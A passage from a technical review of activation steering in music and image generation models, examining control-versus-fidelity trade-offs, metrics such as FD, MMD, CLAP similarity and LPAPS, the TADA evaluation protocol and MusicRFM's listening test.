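where V measures how unevenly steering affects the tokens that the model considers likely. The formula has no term in α itself. Training has already brought cross-entropy to its minimum, and close to a minimum a small move in any direction costs almost nothing. Doubling a small strength quadruples the cost.

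Together these rules imply diminishing returns. Near zero strength, control grows in proportion to strength and quality loss grows with its square, so the first bit of steering always gives the most control for the quality lost. As strength rises, each step loses more quality, and near the top of the S-curve each step also adds less control. Diminishing returns are therefore normal for any steering that works, and are not by themselves a sign of a bad method.

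Taimeskhanov and colleagues tested the predictions on eleven language models with twelve concepts, including joy, evil and mathematics. At each strength they sampled 32 completions for each of 12 prompts and had another model judge whether the concept was present. The resulting curves were mostly S-shaped. Some were not, because punctuation became the most likely next token and the text degenerated. Cross-entropy, measured on a million tokens of web text, rose in every model as steering strength moved away from zero in either direction.

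The resemblance to MusicRFM's curves is suggestive, but music is a different domain, and MMD and FD are not cross-entropy. A simple, direct test would be to compute MusicGen's cross-entropy on real music while steering it at several strengths.

### What happens when the push is large

Taimeskhanov and colleagues find that cross-entropy levels off at very high steering strengths. By then the output no longer depends on the prompt. This happens because of normalization, which rescales a transformer's activations to a standard size before each layer uses them.

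Suppose two prompts give the activations (1, 0) and (−1, 0), which point in opposite directions, and steering adds α times (0, 1) to both. At α = 1 they become (1, 1) and (−1, 1), which are perpendicular. At α = 10 they become (1, 10) and (−1, 10), with a cosine similarity of 0.98. After normalization rescales both to the standard size, the later layers receive almost the same input for the two prompts.

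This would explain the low CLAP similarity at p = 1 and in the experiment that steered toward two attributes at once. However, MusicGen's layers also receive the prompt again through cross-attention, and MMD was still growing at p = 1. MusicRFM seems to have removed much of the prompt's influence, but not all of it.

A common explanation for the damage is that steering pushes activations off the manifold, the region they occupy in normal use. Later layers learned to process activations from that region and may handle others badly. On this account, a small push keeps activations in or near the region, so the later layers still work and the average output moves in the intended direction, but a large push takes them outside it. *Why Steering Works* (2026) models steering with a validity factor that falls as activations leave the manifold. This decline is an assumption of the model, so the model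 isn't evidence for it.

*Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations* (2026) comes closer to testing whether moving activations out of their normal region does harm. The researchers trained a generative model on a language model's activations, then used it to move steered activations back toward the normal region while keeping their meaning. In Llama 8B, this improved the trade-off between concept strength and fluency, which would not be expected if leaving the normal region were harmless.

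The evidence for audio is indirect. Staniszewski and colleagues tracked an automatic score for production quality, which was 7.40 without steering. Steering all layers at full strength lowered it by 0.05 with one method and 0.15 with another, while steering only the layers they had selected barely lowered it. They attribute the difference to activations being pushed out of distribution. These losses are tiny, but the researchers had capped the strength so that steering changed a clip no more than a new prompt would, and they expect larger losses well beyond that range.

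*A Quantized Native Runtime for On-Device Semantic Audio Generation* (Spanio and Rodà, 2026) steered Stable Audio 3 toward tastes, relying on listeners' associations between music and taste, such as high-pitched consonant music with sweetness. The strength α is the length of the added vector as a fraction of the typical activation length, so at α = 1 the added vector is as long as a typical activation. A regressor called wav2taste estimated the taste of each clip, and a CLAP score for texts about sweet-tasting or sour-tasting music provided an independent check. FD, computed on 36 clips per setting, measured the distance from the unsteered clips.

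| Target | α | Change in wav2taste | Change in CLAP score | FD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sweet | 0.10 | +0.075 | +1.05 | 73 |
| Sweet | 0.30 | +0.119 | +2.11 | 515 |
| Sweet | 0.50 | +0.098 | +0.82 | 777 |
| Sweet | 1.00 | −0.025 | −3.88 | 1,257 |
| Sour | 0.10 | +0.419 | +1.77 | 561 |
| Sour | 0.15 | +0.522 | −0.63 | 985 |

For sweetness, the wav2taste regressor's score and the CLAP score both peak at α = 0.30 and then fall, so stronger steering past that point produces less sweetness and more damage to the audio. For sourness, the regressor's score keeps rising between α = 0.10 and 0.15, while the CLAP score drops below its unsteered level. By α = 1, the sour clips had collapsed into something like noise but still received high sourness scores from wav2taste. Spanio and Rodà count steering as genuine only where both scores rise and the distance stays limited.

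The sour result is a reason to be cautious about the plateau in MusicRFM's probe accuracy. An accuracy of 0.96 at p = 1 could mean that nearly every clip still has the target note, or that the probe assigns heavily damaged clips to the right class for some other reason. Zhao and colleagues checked notes with a chromagram only up to η0 = 0.60 with the gate at 0.3. Extending that check to higher values of p would show whether the clips still have the target note.

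### The comparison with classifier-free guidance

When a reviewer raised the cost of strong steering, Zhao and colleagues replied that generative models commonly trade control against fidelity. One of their examples was classifier-free guidance, a standard way to make a model follow its prompt more closely. At each step the model makes one prediction c with the prompt and another, u, without it, then combines them:

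prediction = u + w · (c − u)

Setting w = 1 gives the ordinary prediction, and a larger w exaggerates whatever the prompt changed. As in steering, w is a single number that multiplies a direction, and too large a value makes the result worse. Images, for example, typically become oversaturated.

Guidance strengthens the prompt's influence, so control and prompt adherence are the same goal. Steering toward C♯ adds a goal that isn't in the prompt, and at high strength the two compete. Guidance also changes the model's final predictions, whereas steering changes activations that later layers then process. Guidance has a similar trade-off, so it's unsurprising that MusicRFM has one, but the similarity doesn't show whether MusicRFM's trade-off is a good one.

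### Letting the user choose

Zhao and colleagues let the user choose η0, which they call "an intentional user-facing knob rather than a hyperparameter to optimize". A producer who needs a drone on C♯ may accept a looser match to the prompt than someone adjusting a finished idea would.

This is reasonable where more strength gives more control. When steering toward notes, raising η0 from 0.30 to 0.60 increases accuracy by 36 points but loses some fidelity, and none of the metrics measures whether that trade is worthwhile. But some settings aren't useful to anyone. Raising p from 0.75 to 1 adds 1.3 to MMD and only 0.3 points to accuracy, and the last increase in strength for time signatures is hardly better. For scales, changing the strength has almost no effect over the whole range.

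Taimeskhanov and colleagues suggest first finding the maximum strength at which the output is still varied and still depends on the prompt. The user then picks the strength below that maximum that gives the most of the concept while keeping the loss of quality within a fixed limit. In MusicRFM the maximum would have to differ by attribute, since time signatures at η0 = 0.30 already have twice the MMD of notes at 0.60. It might also have to differ by prompt. In Taimeskhanov and colleagues' analysis, the strength at which a token's probability peaks depends on the context, so a fixed value that suits one song may be too strong for another.

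## Comparing steering methods whose strengths are on different scales

The same steering strength means different things in different methods. MusicRFM multiplies a vector of length 1 by the strength, then weakens it with layer weights and a random gate. Concept Sliders fine-tunes a small add-on to the model's weights for each concept and uses the strength to scale those weight changes. PCI switches to a prompt naming the concept partway through generation, and its strength is the number of steps that use the new prompt. Comparing these methods at equal strength therefore can't show which is better.

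Expressing strength relative to the activations makes steering methods only partly comparable. *Spillover-Aware Multi-Value Steering for Pluralistic LLM Alignment* (2026) makes the added vector about 15% as long as the activation, which takes a coefficient of about 20 in a language model with 8 billion parameters and 26 in one with 3 billion. *Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering* (2026) instead matches several methods by the angle through which they turn the activations, but still sweeps additive steering over its own range of coefficients, from −10 to 10. Vectors of the same relative length can also have very different effects. When Spanio and Rodà added such vectors, FD was 73 for sweetness and 561 for sourness.

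The choice of strengths can decide which method looks better. *FreeSliders* (Ezra, Zisling and colleagues, 2025) compares Concept Sliders with its own method, which adds the difference between a diffusion model's predictions under two opposite prompts. The overall score combines how far the concept moves, how much else changes and how evenly the change builds up. On audio, the two methods scored almost the same at their default strengths, 1.83 for FreeSliders and 1.82 for Concept Sliders. When the researchers chose the range of strengths separately for each concept, FreeSliders scored 2.58 and Concept Sliders 2.20.

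### Comparing control at equal preservation

A better approach is to run each method at many strengths and compare how well the methods control the output when they have changed it by the same amount. The scales of the strengths then don't matter. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) does something similar for language models. For each direction, it uses the highest strength that keeps incoherent answers at or below 10%.

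In MusicRFM's ablations, for example, Zhao and colleagues tried two ways of applying steering more sparsely. One steers only the K layers with the best probes, and the other applies steering at random with probability p.

| Setting | FD | MMD | CLAP similarity | Probe accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 4 layers | 0.109 | 0.192 | 0.309 | 0.398 |
| Gate, p = 0.15 | 0.108 | 0.163 | 0.348 | 0.348 |
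| Top 8 layers | 0.157 | 0.448 | 0.291 | 0.678 |
| Gate, p = 0.30 | 0.118 | 0.272 | 0.306 | 0.697 |
| Top 12 layers | 0.225 | 0.919 | 0.263 | 0.882 |
| Gate, p = 0.45 | 0.197 | 0.769 | 0.287 | 0.884 |

The gate at p = 0.30 is better than the top eight layers on every metric, so choosing it involves no trade-off. Their accuracies are close enough to count as a tie. The main difference is in MMD, which is 0.272 for the gate and 0.448 for the top eight layers.

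Of the two weakest settings, steering four layers gives higher accuracy, while the gate at p = 0.15 changes the music less and keeps a higher CLAP similarity. Linear interpolation between the gate's results at p = 0.15 and p = 0.30 lets us compare the two methods at the same MMD. At an MMD of 0.192, the gate's interpolated accuracy is about 0.44, compared with 0.398 for steering four layers. The gate is therefore probably better here too, although its true curve between those two points may not be straight.

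You can also compare preservation at settings where the methods have similar control. Steering the top 12 layers and using the gate at p = 0.45 give almost the same probe accuracy, but the gate has the lower MMD. The gate's advantage has to disappear at the strongest settings, because steering all 48 layers is the same as opening the gate on every step.

An ablation of the layer weights gives a rough idea of the noise in these numbers. Zhao and colleagues tried four formulas for turning probe scores into weights. The formulas barely differ, and all four give a layer halfway up the scale a weight between 0.47 and 0.50, but MMD ranged from 2.575 to 2.710 and CLAP similarity from 0.166 to 0.194. The formula they adopted did best, but this may be chance. The CLAP gap of 0.015 between the top eight layers and the gate at p = 0.30 is also small enough to be noise, while the MMD gap of 0.176 between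 the same two methods is probably real.

Some methods have several settings that need to be varied together. *Zero-Shot Unsupervised and Text-Based Audio Editing Using DDPM Inversion* (Manor and Michaeli, 2024) describes an audio editor with a guidance factor and a starting step, both of which trade closeness to the new text against closeness to the original recording. A fair comparison would try all combinations of the two settings and, at each level of closeness to the original, use the result that best matches the new text. MusicRFM has at least three such settings: η0, the layer weights and the gate.

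### LPAPS, a distance for each clip

FD and MMD compare whole sets of clips. Learned Perceptual Audio Patch Similarity (LPAPS) compares each steered clip with its own unsteered version, then averages over clips. Despite its name it is a distance, so 0 means no change. *InstructAV2AV* (2026), a paper on editing sound and video together, gives an explicit formula:

LPAPS = Σ_ℓ Avg ‖ĥ_ℓ(unsteered) − ĥ_ℓ(steered)‖²

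Here ĥ_ℓ is the activation at layer ℓ of an audio encoder, scaled to length 1, and the average is over positions in the clip. If the two clips' activations have a cosine similarity of 0.9 at every layer and position, each squared distance is 2 − 2 × 0.9 = 0.2, and an encoder with 12 layers gives an LPAPS of 2.4. An encoder with 24 layers would give 4.8, so values from different encoders aren't comparable.

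The encoder is often CLAP. *Polyphonia* (2026), a paper on changing the timbre of one part in a recording, uses a single CLAP checkpoint for both LPAPS and text similarity. If that checkpoint is insensitive to some kind of damage, the damage may not show up on either axis.

Comparing each steered clip with its unsteered original would detect the swap of jazz and techno prompts that leaves FD near zero. This comparison suits diffusion models, where both runs can start from the same noise. Staniszewski and colleagues, who built their evaluation around LPAPS, write that it extends easily to models such as MusicGen. But in MusicGen, one changed token can change the rest of the clip. A MusicGen study would first need to measure LPAPS between two unsteered clips from the same prompt to establish a noise floor.

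### The TADA protocol

Staniszewski and colleagues' paper, *TADA!*, compares eight methods on Ace-Step, a text-to-music diffusion model, for nine concepts such as piano, tempo and vocal gender. For each method and concept, the protocol works as follows:

1. **Generate.** They produce 30-second clips from 100 prompts at 31 strengths: 15 positive, 15 negative and zero.
2. **Calibrate.** They measure the LPAPS that PCI causes at full strength, when the new prompt applies at every step. They then set each method's maximum strength, αmax, to cause the same distance.
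3. **Measure preservation.** The score is p(α) = LPAPS(αmax) − LPAPS(α). It is highest with no steering and falls to 0 at the maximum strength.
4. **Measure alignment.** The score is Δa(α) = sign(α) · (a(α) − a(0)), where a is the similarity between the clips and a text such as "a piano song". They compute it once with CLAP and once with MuQ, a model specialised for music. The sign makes a fall in similarity count as success when the aim is to remove the piano.
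5. **Take the area.** They plot alignment against preservation and compute the area under the curve (AUC). A larger area means more of the concept for the same change in the music.

Suppose the maximum LPAPS is 4. Method A raises similarity by 0.06 at a distance of 2 and by 0.08 at a distance of 4, while method B raises it by 0.03 and 0.15. With straight lines between the points, the area under A's curve is 0.20 and the area under B's is 0.21. If the maximum were 2, the areas would be 0.06 and 0.03, and A would clearly rank higher.

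The ranking can therefore depend on how much change the researcher allows. Staniszewski and colleagues allow as much as a new prompt would cause, which is a natural reference but more than a musician who wants a small adjustment would need. Also reporting the area for half the window would show whether the same method ranks first at both scales.

They also measure smoothness and audio quality. Smoothness, which they take from Ezra and colleagues, measures how evenly the concept grows as strength rises. It is the standard deviation of the gaps between successive alignment gains, after rescaling the gains to run from 0 to 1. Gains of 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1 have equal gaps and score 0, while gains of 0, 0, 0, 1 and 1 score 0.43. They measure audio quality with Audiobox Aesthetics, a model that rates clips from 1 to 10, and average its ratings for enjoyment, usefulness, production complexity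 and production quality over 30 evenly spaced levels of preservation.

### Which methods come out ahead

Three of the methods steer activations. Contrastive Activation Addition (CAA) adds the average difference between activations with and without the concept. AUSteer keeps only the dimensions that differ most consistently. The third method builds its vector from sparse autoencoder (SAE) features. The localized versions act only on layers 7 and 8 of Ace-Step's 24 cross-attention layers. Staniszewski and colleagues chose these layers by feeding a concept's text to one layer at a time and measuring how far the output moved toward the concept.

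| Method | AUC, MuQ | AUC, CLAP | Smoothness, MuQ (lower is better) | Audio quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAE, localized | 0.118 | 0.070 | 0.057 | 6.770 |
| CAA, localized | 0.104 | 0.065 | 0.063 | 6.792 |
| AUSteer, localized | 0.096 | 0.063 | 0.054 | 6.775 |
| Concept Sliders | 0.086 | 0.067 | 0.056 | 6.762 |
| PCI | 0.084 | 0.049 | 0.185 | 6.803 |
| AUSteer, all layers | 0.081 | 0.058 | 0.212 | 6.758 |
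| FreeSliders | 0.079 | 0.049 | 0.055 | 6.790 |
| CAA, all layers | 0.075 | 0.046 | 0.092 | 6.787 |
| Token Embeddings | 0.035 | 0.024 | 0.267 | 6.776 |
| Text Embeddings | 0.014 | 0.011 | 0.439 | 6.690 |

The last two methods alter the embedding of the prompt. Text Embeddings does badly because its changes soon exceed the permitted distance.

Localizing steering to two layers helps CAA and AUSteer, but not every method. When Staniszewski and colleagues restricted Concept Sliders to the same two layers, it lost 21% of its MuQ area and 25% of its CLAP area.

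SAE steering was also tuned more extensively. For each concept, they tried 36 combinations of feature counts on 20 separate prompts and kept the best, while for Concept Sliders they chose among three sizes of add-on. Using separate prompts limits the bias from picking the best setting, but some of SAE steering's lead may come from the finer search.

The smoothness scores can be misleading when a method has little effect. The Text Embeddings method scores above 2 for some individual concepts, which would be impossible if the gains lay between 0 and 1. The rescaling probably divides by a maximum close to zero, which magnifies random fluctuations. A method can therefore get a poor smoothness score because it is weak rather than because its effect is jumpy.

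FreeSliders and Concept Sliders rank in the opposite order to Ezra and colleagues' results on Stable Audio Open, where FreeSliders scored higher. The different model and concepts could explain this, but so could the scoring. Ezra and colleagues divide the range of the concept by 1 plus the average LPAPS, without matching the methods on either. The ranges were similar, 6.04 for FreeSliders and 5.78 for Concept Sliders, so FreeSliders scored higher mainly because its LPAPS was lower (2.13 against 2.72). Running Concept Sliders at a lower strength would have reduced both its range and its LPAPS, and the published scores don't show which method would then have scored higher.

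### When CLAP and MuQ disagree

Concept Sliders ranks fourth by MuQ, with an area 27% smaller than SAE steering's, but second by CLAP, 4% behind. A reader who saw only the CLAP column would conclude that fine-tuning a small add-on works about as well as the best activation steering.

CLAP and MuQ disagree more on vocal gender. Among the 15 variants that Staniszewski and colleagues compare, including localized versions, AUSteer on all layers has the largest CLAP area (0.118) but ranks eighth by MuQ (0.019). Concept Sliders ranks first by MuQ (0.076) and ninth by CLAP (0.086).

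CLAP and MuQ were both checked against measurements that use no text. For vocal gender, the singing in SAE-steered clips was isolated and run through a gender classifier. Across steering strengths, the classifier's average output correlated at 0.965 with CLAP and 0.830 with MuQ, which favors CLAP for this concept. For tempo, the correlations with onset rate were 0.986 for CLAP and 0.982 for MuQ.

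These correlations are weaker evidence than they look, because they compare averages at successive strengths of one method, and any two measures that rise steadily with strength will correlate highly. One could choose between CLAP's ranking and MuQ's by running the gender classifier on clips from all the methods at matched LPAPS.

The result depends less on how they measure preservation. Staniszewski and colleagues replaced LPAPS with four measures that involve no trained encoder:

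- **Harmony:** how similar the chromagrams are, frame by frame.
- **Rhythm:** how well the detected beats coincide.
- **Melody:** how often the tracked pitches agree.
- **Structure:** whether the same parts of the piece resemble each other.

With MuQ as the alignment model, localized SAE steering had the largest area with all four preservation measures. With CLAP, the top methods were close together, and Concept Sliders had a slightly larger area on structure, 0.017 to 0.016. Changing the similarity model therefore affects the order of the top methods more than changing the preservation measure does.

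### Production quality as strength grows

Except for Text Embeddings, the methods' average quality scores are within 0.05 of each other. That average includes production complexity, so a busier arrangement could offset a loss of clarity. Staniszewski and colleagues therefore also track production quality alone. The table shows how much production quality changes from the unsteered clips when steering adds a concept.

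| Method | 20% of maximum strength | 40% | 60% | 80% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAA, all layers | −0.028 | −0.045 | −0.051 | −0.055 | −0.047 |
| CAA, localized | +0.024 | +0.041 | +0.049 | +0.059 | +0.096 |
| AUSteer, all layers | +0.008 | −0.043 | −0.090 | −0.137 | −0.154 |
| AUSteer, localized | +0.030 | +0.043 | +0.015 | −0.001 | −0.010 |
| SAE, localized | +0.046 | +0.067 | +0.045 | +0.034 | +0.030 |

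AUSteer on all layers loses quality almost steadily as strength increases, while CAA on all layers loses a little at first and then levels off. The methods are compared at equal LPAPS only in the last column, because the calibration matches them at the maximum strength.

Localized CAA's gain of 0.096 probably arises because the rating model gives higher scores to some of the added concepts, such as piano or jazz, since steering is unlikely to have made the recordings clearer. Staniszewski and colleagues left mood out of this test because it biases the score directly. A similar but smaller bias from the other concepts could hide a real loss of quality.

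### The same comparison for images

In *SteeringDiffusion*, Wu and Summa (2026) match image-steering methods by preservation. They train a small module that rescales and shifts the activations of the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5 toward a style of painting. A single number s sets the module's strength. They compare it with LoRA, the kind of add-on to the weights that Concept Sliders uses. A multiplier m sets LoRA's strength.

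Their measure of preservation, CLIP-I, is the cosine between the CLIP embeddings of the steered image and the unsteered one. For control, they average the embeddings of reference images in the target style to get a prototype μ, then compute

style shift = max(0, cos(steered, μ) − cos(unsteered, μ))

This is like measuring the distance to recordings that have the target attribute, and it doesn't require describing the style in words. The table pairs settings with similar CLIP-I scores.

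| CLIP-I, steering | CLIP-I, LoRA | Style shift, steering | Style shift, LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.974 (s = 0.5) | 0.972 (m = 0.25) | 0.0125 | 0.0094 |
| 0.931 (s = 1.0) | 0.930 (m = 0.5) | 0.0240 | 0.0170 |
| 0.867 (s = 1.5) | 0.877 (m = 0.75) | 0.0449 | 0.0249 |

At equal CLIP-I, steering produces 33% more style shift than LoRA in the first pair and 41% more in the second. At a nominal strength of 0.5, LoRA produces the larger style shift, 0.0170 against 0.0125, but it also changes the image more.

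In the third pair, steering has an advantage of 80%, but the pair is less closely matched because the steered images have changed more. Interpolating between steering's last two settings gives a style shift of about 0.042 at LoRA's CLIP-I of 0.877. This reduces the advantage to about 67%, which is still the largest of the three.

LoRA's curve also reverses at high multipliers, where the image keeps changing but the style shift levels off and then falls. These settings are worse on both axes than weaker ones, so a researcher should report where the reversal begins and not extend the window to include it. Steering showed no reversal in any of the four styles over the strengths Wu and Summa tested.

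Both measures come from the same CLIP model, which raises the same concern as using one CLAP checkpoint for both LPAPS and alignment. Wu and Summa checked the pattern with LPIPS, the image counterpart of LPAPS, but did not use human judges. Staniszewski and colleagues ran a listening study alongside their automatic measures.

### The uncertainty around a curve

The standard errors in the TADA comparison make some differences between areas look less certain than they are. CAA has a MuQ area of 0.104 ± 0.019 when localized and 0.075 ± 0.016 on all layers, so the ranges overlap. Most of that error reflects differences between concepts, which affect both versions. For example, the area for localized CAA is 0.206 for jazz and 0.018 for vocal gender.

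Subtracting the areas concept by concept removes this shared variation. The table does so with the published results for the nine concepts.

| Comparison | Similarity model | Mean difference in area | Standard error | Concepts where the first is ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAA, localized vs all layers | MuQ | 0.029 | 0.007 | 9 of 9 |
| SAE vs CAA, both localized | MuQ | 0.014 | 0.007 | 7 of 9 |
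| SAE, localized vs Concept Sliders | MuQ | 0.032 | 0.013 | 7 of 9 |
| SAE, localized vs Concept Sliders | CLAP | 0.002 | 0.005 | 6 of 9 |

The benefit of localizing CAA is well supported. The evidence that SAE steering beats localized CAA is only suggestive, and the CLAP scores give no evidence that SAE steering beats Concept Sliders.

These errors describe variation between concepts, but a curve for a single concept needs an uncertainty band that reflects the choice of prompts. A researcher can get one by repeatedly drawing 100 prompts at random with replacement, keeping all 31 strengths for each prompt together, and recomputing the curve from each draw. Each round should repeat the calibration, because LPAPS is also an estimate and errors in it shift the points along the horizontal axis. Using the same draws for two methods gives an interval for the difference between their areas. Generating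 the clips again with new seeds would include variation from the model's own randomness.

This resampling works less well for MusicRFM's curves, which have FD or MMD on one axis. Repeated clips reduce the variety of a set and can raise its distance from the reference even when steering has no effect. Generating several new batches at each strength would give a more reliable band.

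## Whether the four metrics together show control without loss of quality

Each of the four metrics can mislead when read alone, but papers on steering report them side by side, so one metric might catch what another misses. The argument that combines them has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Probe accuracy rose, so the attribute is present.
2. FD and MMD stayed small, so the music kept its quality.
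3. CLAP similarity stayed flat, so the music still follows the prompt.
4. Therefore steering adds the attribute at little cost.

Zhao and colleagues reason along these lines when they write that moderate strengths "can balance concept control with distributional fidelity while maintaining prompt adherence".

The argument works only if every serious failure noticeably changes at least one of the metrics. Swapping the jazz and techno prompts, for example, leaves FD near zero but would lower CLAP similarity. Constructed cases can show whether one metric also detects what another misses when the fault is harder to detect.

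### Four constructed cases

Suppose that FD, MMD and CLAP similarity all use the same CLAP encoder, that every embedding has length 1, and that MMD uses CMMD's settings. Suppose also that the mean of the unsteered embeddings has a squared length of 0.5, so their total variance is also 0.5, because the two add up to 1. Unsteered clips have a CLAP similarity of 0.332 with their own prompts, as in MusicRFM, and 0.10 with other prompts. The 0.5 and the 0.10 are assumptions, and the figures below leave out sampling error.

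| Case | FD | MMD | CLAP similarity | Probe accuracy | Verdict from the metrics | What really happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One good clip repeated for every prompt | 1.0 | 5 | 0.10 | 100% | severe damage | variety and prompts lost |
| An artefact that the encoder ignores | below 0.001 | below 0.01 | 0.31 to 0.35 | high | control at no cost | audible damage |
| A musically right change to every clip | 0.09 | 0.9 | about 0.33 | high | control at a cost | control, no damage |
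| An output that satisfies the probe and no listener | near 0 | near 0 | about 0.33 | high | control at no cost | no control |

Steering toward C♯ makes the model return one excellent C♯ clip for all 250 prompts. The clip is about as far from the average unsteered embedding as an ordinary clip, which contributes 0.5 to FD. The steered set has no variance, so the whole unsteered variance contributes another 0.5. CLAP similarity drops to the level of mismatched pairs. Probe accuracy does not detect the failure, but FD, MMD and CLAP similarity do.

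Zhao and colleagues' results for notes at η0 = 0.60 with a second attribute look much like this, with an FD of 0.927, an MMD of 4.725 and a CLAP similarity of 0.133. The resemblance is only weak support for their suggestion that combined steering makes the music less varied, because it depends on the assumed variance.

Partial repetition is much harder to detect. If 5% of the clips turn into the same broken clip, the average embedding moves by 5% of the distance to that clip. This adds 0.05² × 0.5 = 0.00125 to FD, and the change in covariance adds at most about 0.024. MMD rises by 0.0125, and CLAP similarity falls by about 0.012. Changes this small could easily be mistaken for noise in a study with 250 clips.

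Jeong tested a similar case in *Optimal Transport Audio Distance with Learned Riemannian Ground Metrics* by replacing part of a set of 2,000 environmental sounds with copies of a single outlying embedding. With up to 5% of the set replaced, KAD fluctuated around zero. FD responded, but after each metric was scaled by its response to scattered noise, FD's response was 1.9 to 3.6 times weaker than that of a distance that matches individual clips.

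All four metrics can miss an audible artefact. Suppose steering produces the right note but adds a faint, unpleasant warble that moves no clip's CLAP embedding by more than 0.02. FD between the clips with and without the warble is then at most 0.02² = 0.0004, because matching each clip with its clean version already gives an average squared distance that small. MMD is at most 0.004 with CMMD's settings, and CLAP similarity changes by at most 0.02. The probe takes MusicGen's activations as input, not the CLAP embedding, so the warble might affect its output, but its accuracy falls only if the warble makes it predict the wrong note.

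Suppose steering moves every song to the requested key without reducing quality, and the average embedding moves by 0.3 while the spread stays the same. FD is then 0.09 and MMD is 0.9, which is about MusicRFM's MMD for keys at η0 = 0.30. A reader who treats distance as a loss of quality would therefore mistake a successful edit for a harmful one.

Steering could raise probe accuracy without producing an audible C♯, by adding a slight tone colour that the probe learned to associate with that note. If this took a loud drone, the other metrics would probably change. But if the music barely changes, the distances stay near zero, CLAP similarity stays flat, and listeners hear neither a C♯ nor a loss of quality. The chromagram results in MusicRFM make this second case unlikely for notes, but no such check exists for intervals, scales, chord progressions or time signatures.

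Two of the four cases therefore pass all four metrics. The ignored artefact passes although the music is worse, and the probe-only output passes although the attribute is absent. In the probe-only case, adding FD, MMD and CLAP similarity to the probe result makes the false conclusion look safer, because a method that barely changes the output scores well on all three.

The four metrics are better at exposing a bad method than at confirming a good one. When Zhao and colleagues steered every layer at every step, FD rose and CLAP similarity fell by half, and few readers would need a listening test to suspect a problem. But stable metrics don't establish that the music is undamaged, because some artefacts may not affect them.

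### When the distances and the similarity share an encoder

Two metrics support each other most when they fail for unrelated reasons. For example, if a distance metric and CLAP similarity each miss one in five kinds of damage, and their misses are independent, 4% of the kinds go undetected by both. If they use the same encoder and miss exactly the same kinds, that figure is 20%, and the second metric detects nothing that the first missed.

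The ignored artefact is an extreme example of this correlated error. The warble moves the encoder's embeddings by at most 0.02, which limits how much it can change any of the three metrics. Jeong shows that the same kind of limit applies even to a distance that matches individual clips.

Correlated error can also produce false alarms. If the encoder gives bagpipes an unusual embedding, steering toward bagpipes could raise FD and MMD and lower CLAP similarity. These changes would look like three separate signs that the music had been damaged, but they would all come from the same quirk of the encoder.

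It is unclear whether this affects MusicRFM, because the encoder behind its distances is unknown. But the risk is general, because evidence from listeners encourages researchers to use the same encoder for FD and CLAP similarity. In *Benchmarking Music Generation Models and Metrics via Human Preference Studies*, Grötschla, Solak and colleagues (2025) tested five encoders for FD and seven CLAP checkpoints for similarity to the text. A LAION-CLAP checkpoint trained on music did best on both. A researcher who followed these results would use it for both metrics, making them more likely to fail together.

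Using a different encoder for each metric helps to make the metrics independent but does not guarantee it. Seven of the eight encoders that Jeong compares were trained on AudioSet, a large collection of labelled YouTube clips. All seven could therefore miss damage that rarely occurs in those clips, such as the artefacts of a steered music model.

### MusicRFM's listening test

Listeners can hear an artefact that an encoder ignores, so a listening test could detect quality loss that the four metrics miss. Zhao and colleagues ran one with 12 participants from a computer science forum at their university. The participants had a mean age of 23.6 and an average of 9.6 years of musical experience. Each rated the same 24 clips, two for every combination of three setups and four attributes. One of the setups, the naive one, steers every layer at every step.

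| Attribute | No steering | Naive steering | MusicRFM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chords | 59.71 | 69.21 | 73.46 |
| Intervals | 54.75 | 62.58 | 70.33 |
| Notes | 57.08 | 68.13 | 72.88 |
| Tempo | 55.75 | 73.33 | 73.38 |

MusicRFM scores highest on every attribute, and for notes it scores 15.8 points higher than no steering. But participants gave one score for both audio quality and adherence to the requested control. An unsteered clip would contain the requested note only by chance, so it was likely to lose points however good it sounded.

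Suppose the score is the average of a quality rating and an adherence rating. Unsteered clips with a quality of 80 and an adherence of 34 would score 57, and steered clips with a quality of 65 and an adherence of 81 would score 73. The published scores for notes are almost exactly the same, so they are equally compatible with a 15-point loss of quality and with no loss at all.

Comparing the two steered setups is more informative about quality. In Zhao and colleagues' ablation, steering everywhere gave higher probe accuracy than steering with the gate, so the naive clips are unlikely to have lost points for weak control. MusicRFM still scored 4 to 8 points higher for chords, intervals and notes, which suggests that listeners heard less damage in its clips. The two setups tied for tempo.

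The test also gives little support for using probe accuracy to compare control across attributes. At η0 = 0.60, the probe finds the target in 82% of clips for notes, 34% for chords and 22% for intervals. Yet in the test, the gain over no steering was about the same for notes (15.8 points) and intervals (15.6), and only slightly smaller for chords (13.8). The probe may underestimate control of chords and intervals in full arrangements, as Zhao and colleagues believe. But the description of the test doesn't give the steering strength used for its clips, so they may not match any row of the results table.

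With only two examples per setup and attribute, one unusually good or bad clip could also shift a score by several points. The published standard deviations, between 4 and 7 points, are not enough to determine how much the results would change with other clips. Modrzejewski and colleagues recommend reporting an interval for the difference between systems, from a model that accounts for raters and items. They also recommend stating how the clips were sampled and whether their loudness was matched.

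### What the reviewers heard and asked for

The reviewer who heard harm to the music on MusicRFM's demo page also found some of the controls there effective, including the one for augmented chords. If the reviewer was right, the metrics missed the harm and understated the control.

Zhao and colleagues accepted the point about control and added that low probe accuracy does not necessarily mean that listeners perceive weak control. On quality, they added examples to the page but did not explain why the distances and CLAP similarity might have failed to detect the harm.

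Another reviewer's biggest concern was that rising FD and MMD implied a loss of musicality. The reviewer called 12 participants insufficient and asked about larger tests of fidelity and musicality. Zhao and colleagues replied that they did not intend to run any, given the two-week response period, and pointed to their new external evaluators instead.

Those evaluators measure only whether the attribute is present, so they help with the first premise of the joint argument but not the second. The reviewer was still satisfied overall and offered to raise a score from 8 to 10.

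### A study with separate questions

Staniszewski and colleagues ran a larger listening study for *TADA!* because, they write, objective metrics "only loosely correlate" with perceived musical quality. They collected 1,279 ratings from 32 listeners over 15 trials, which covered piano, female vocals and tempo. Listeners rated seven steering methods, each applied both to all layers and only to the selected ones. They answered three questions on a scale from 1 to 5:

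- **Seamless edit:** did the concept appear without breaking the original audio?
- **Audio quality:** how good does the clip sound?
- **Smoothness:** how gradual is the change as steering grows stronger?

Asking about quality separately avoids the main problem with MusicRFM's test, because strong control can't make up for poor sound on that question. The question about seamless edits still combines control and quality, so a low rating could mean either that the piano never appeared or that it ruined the song.

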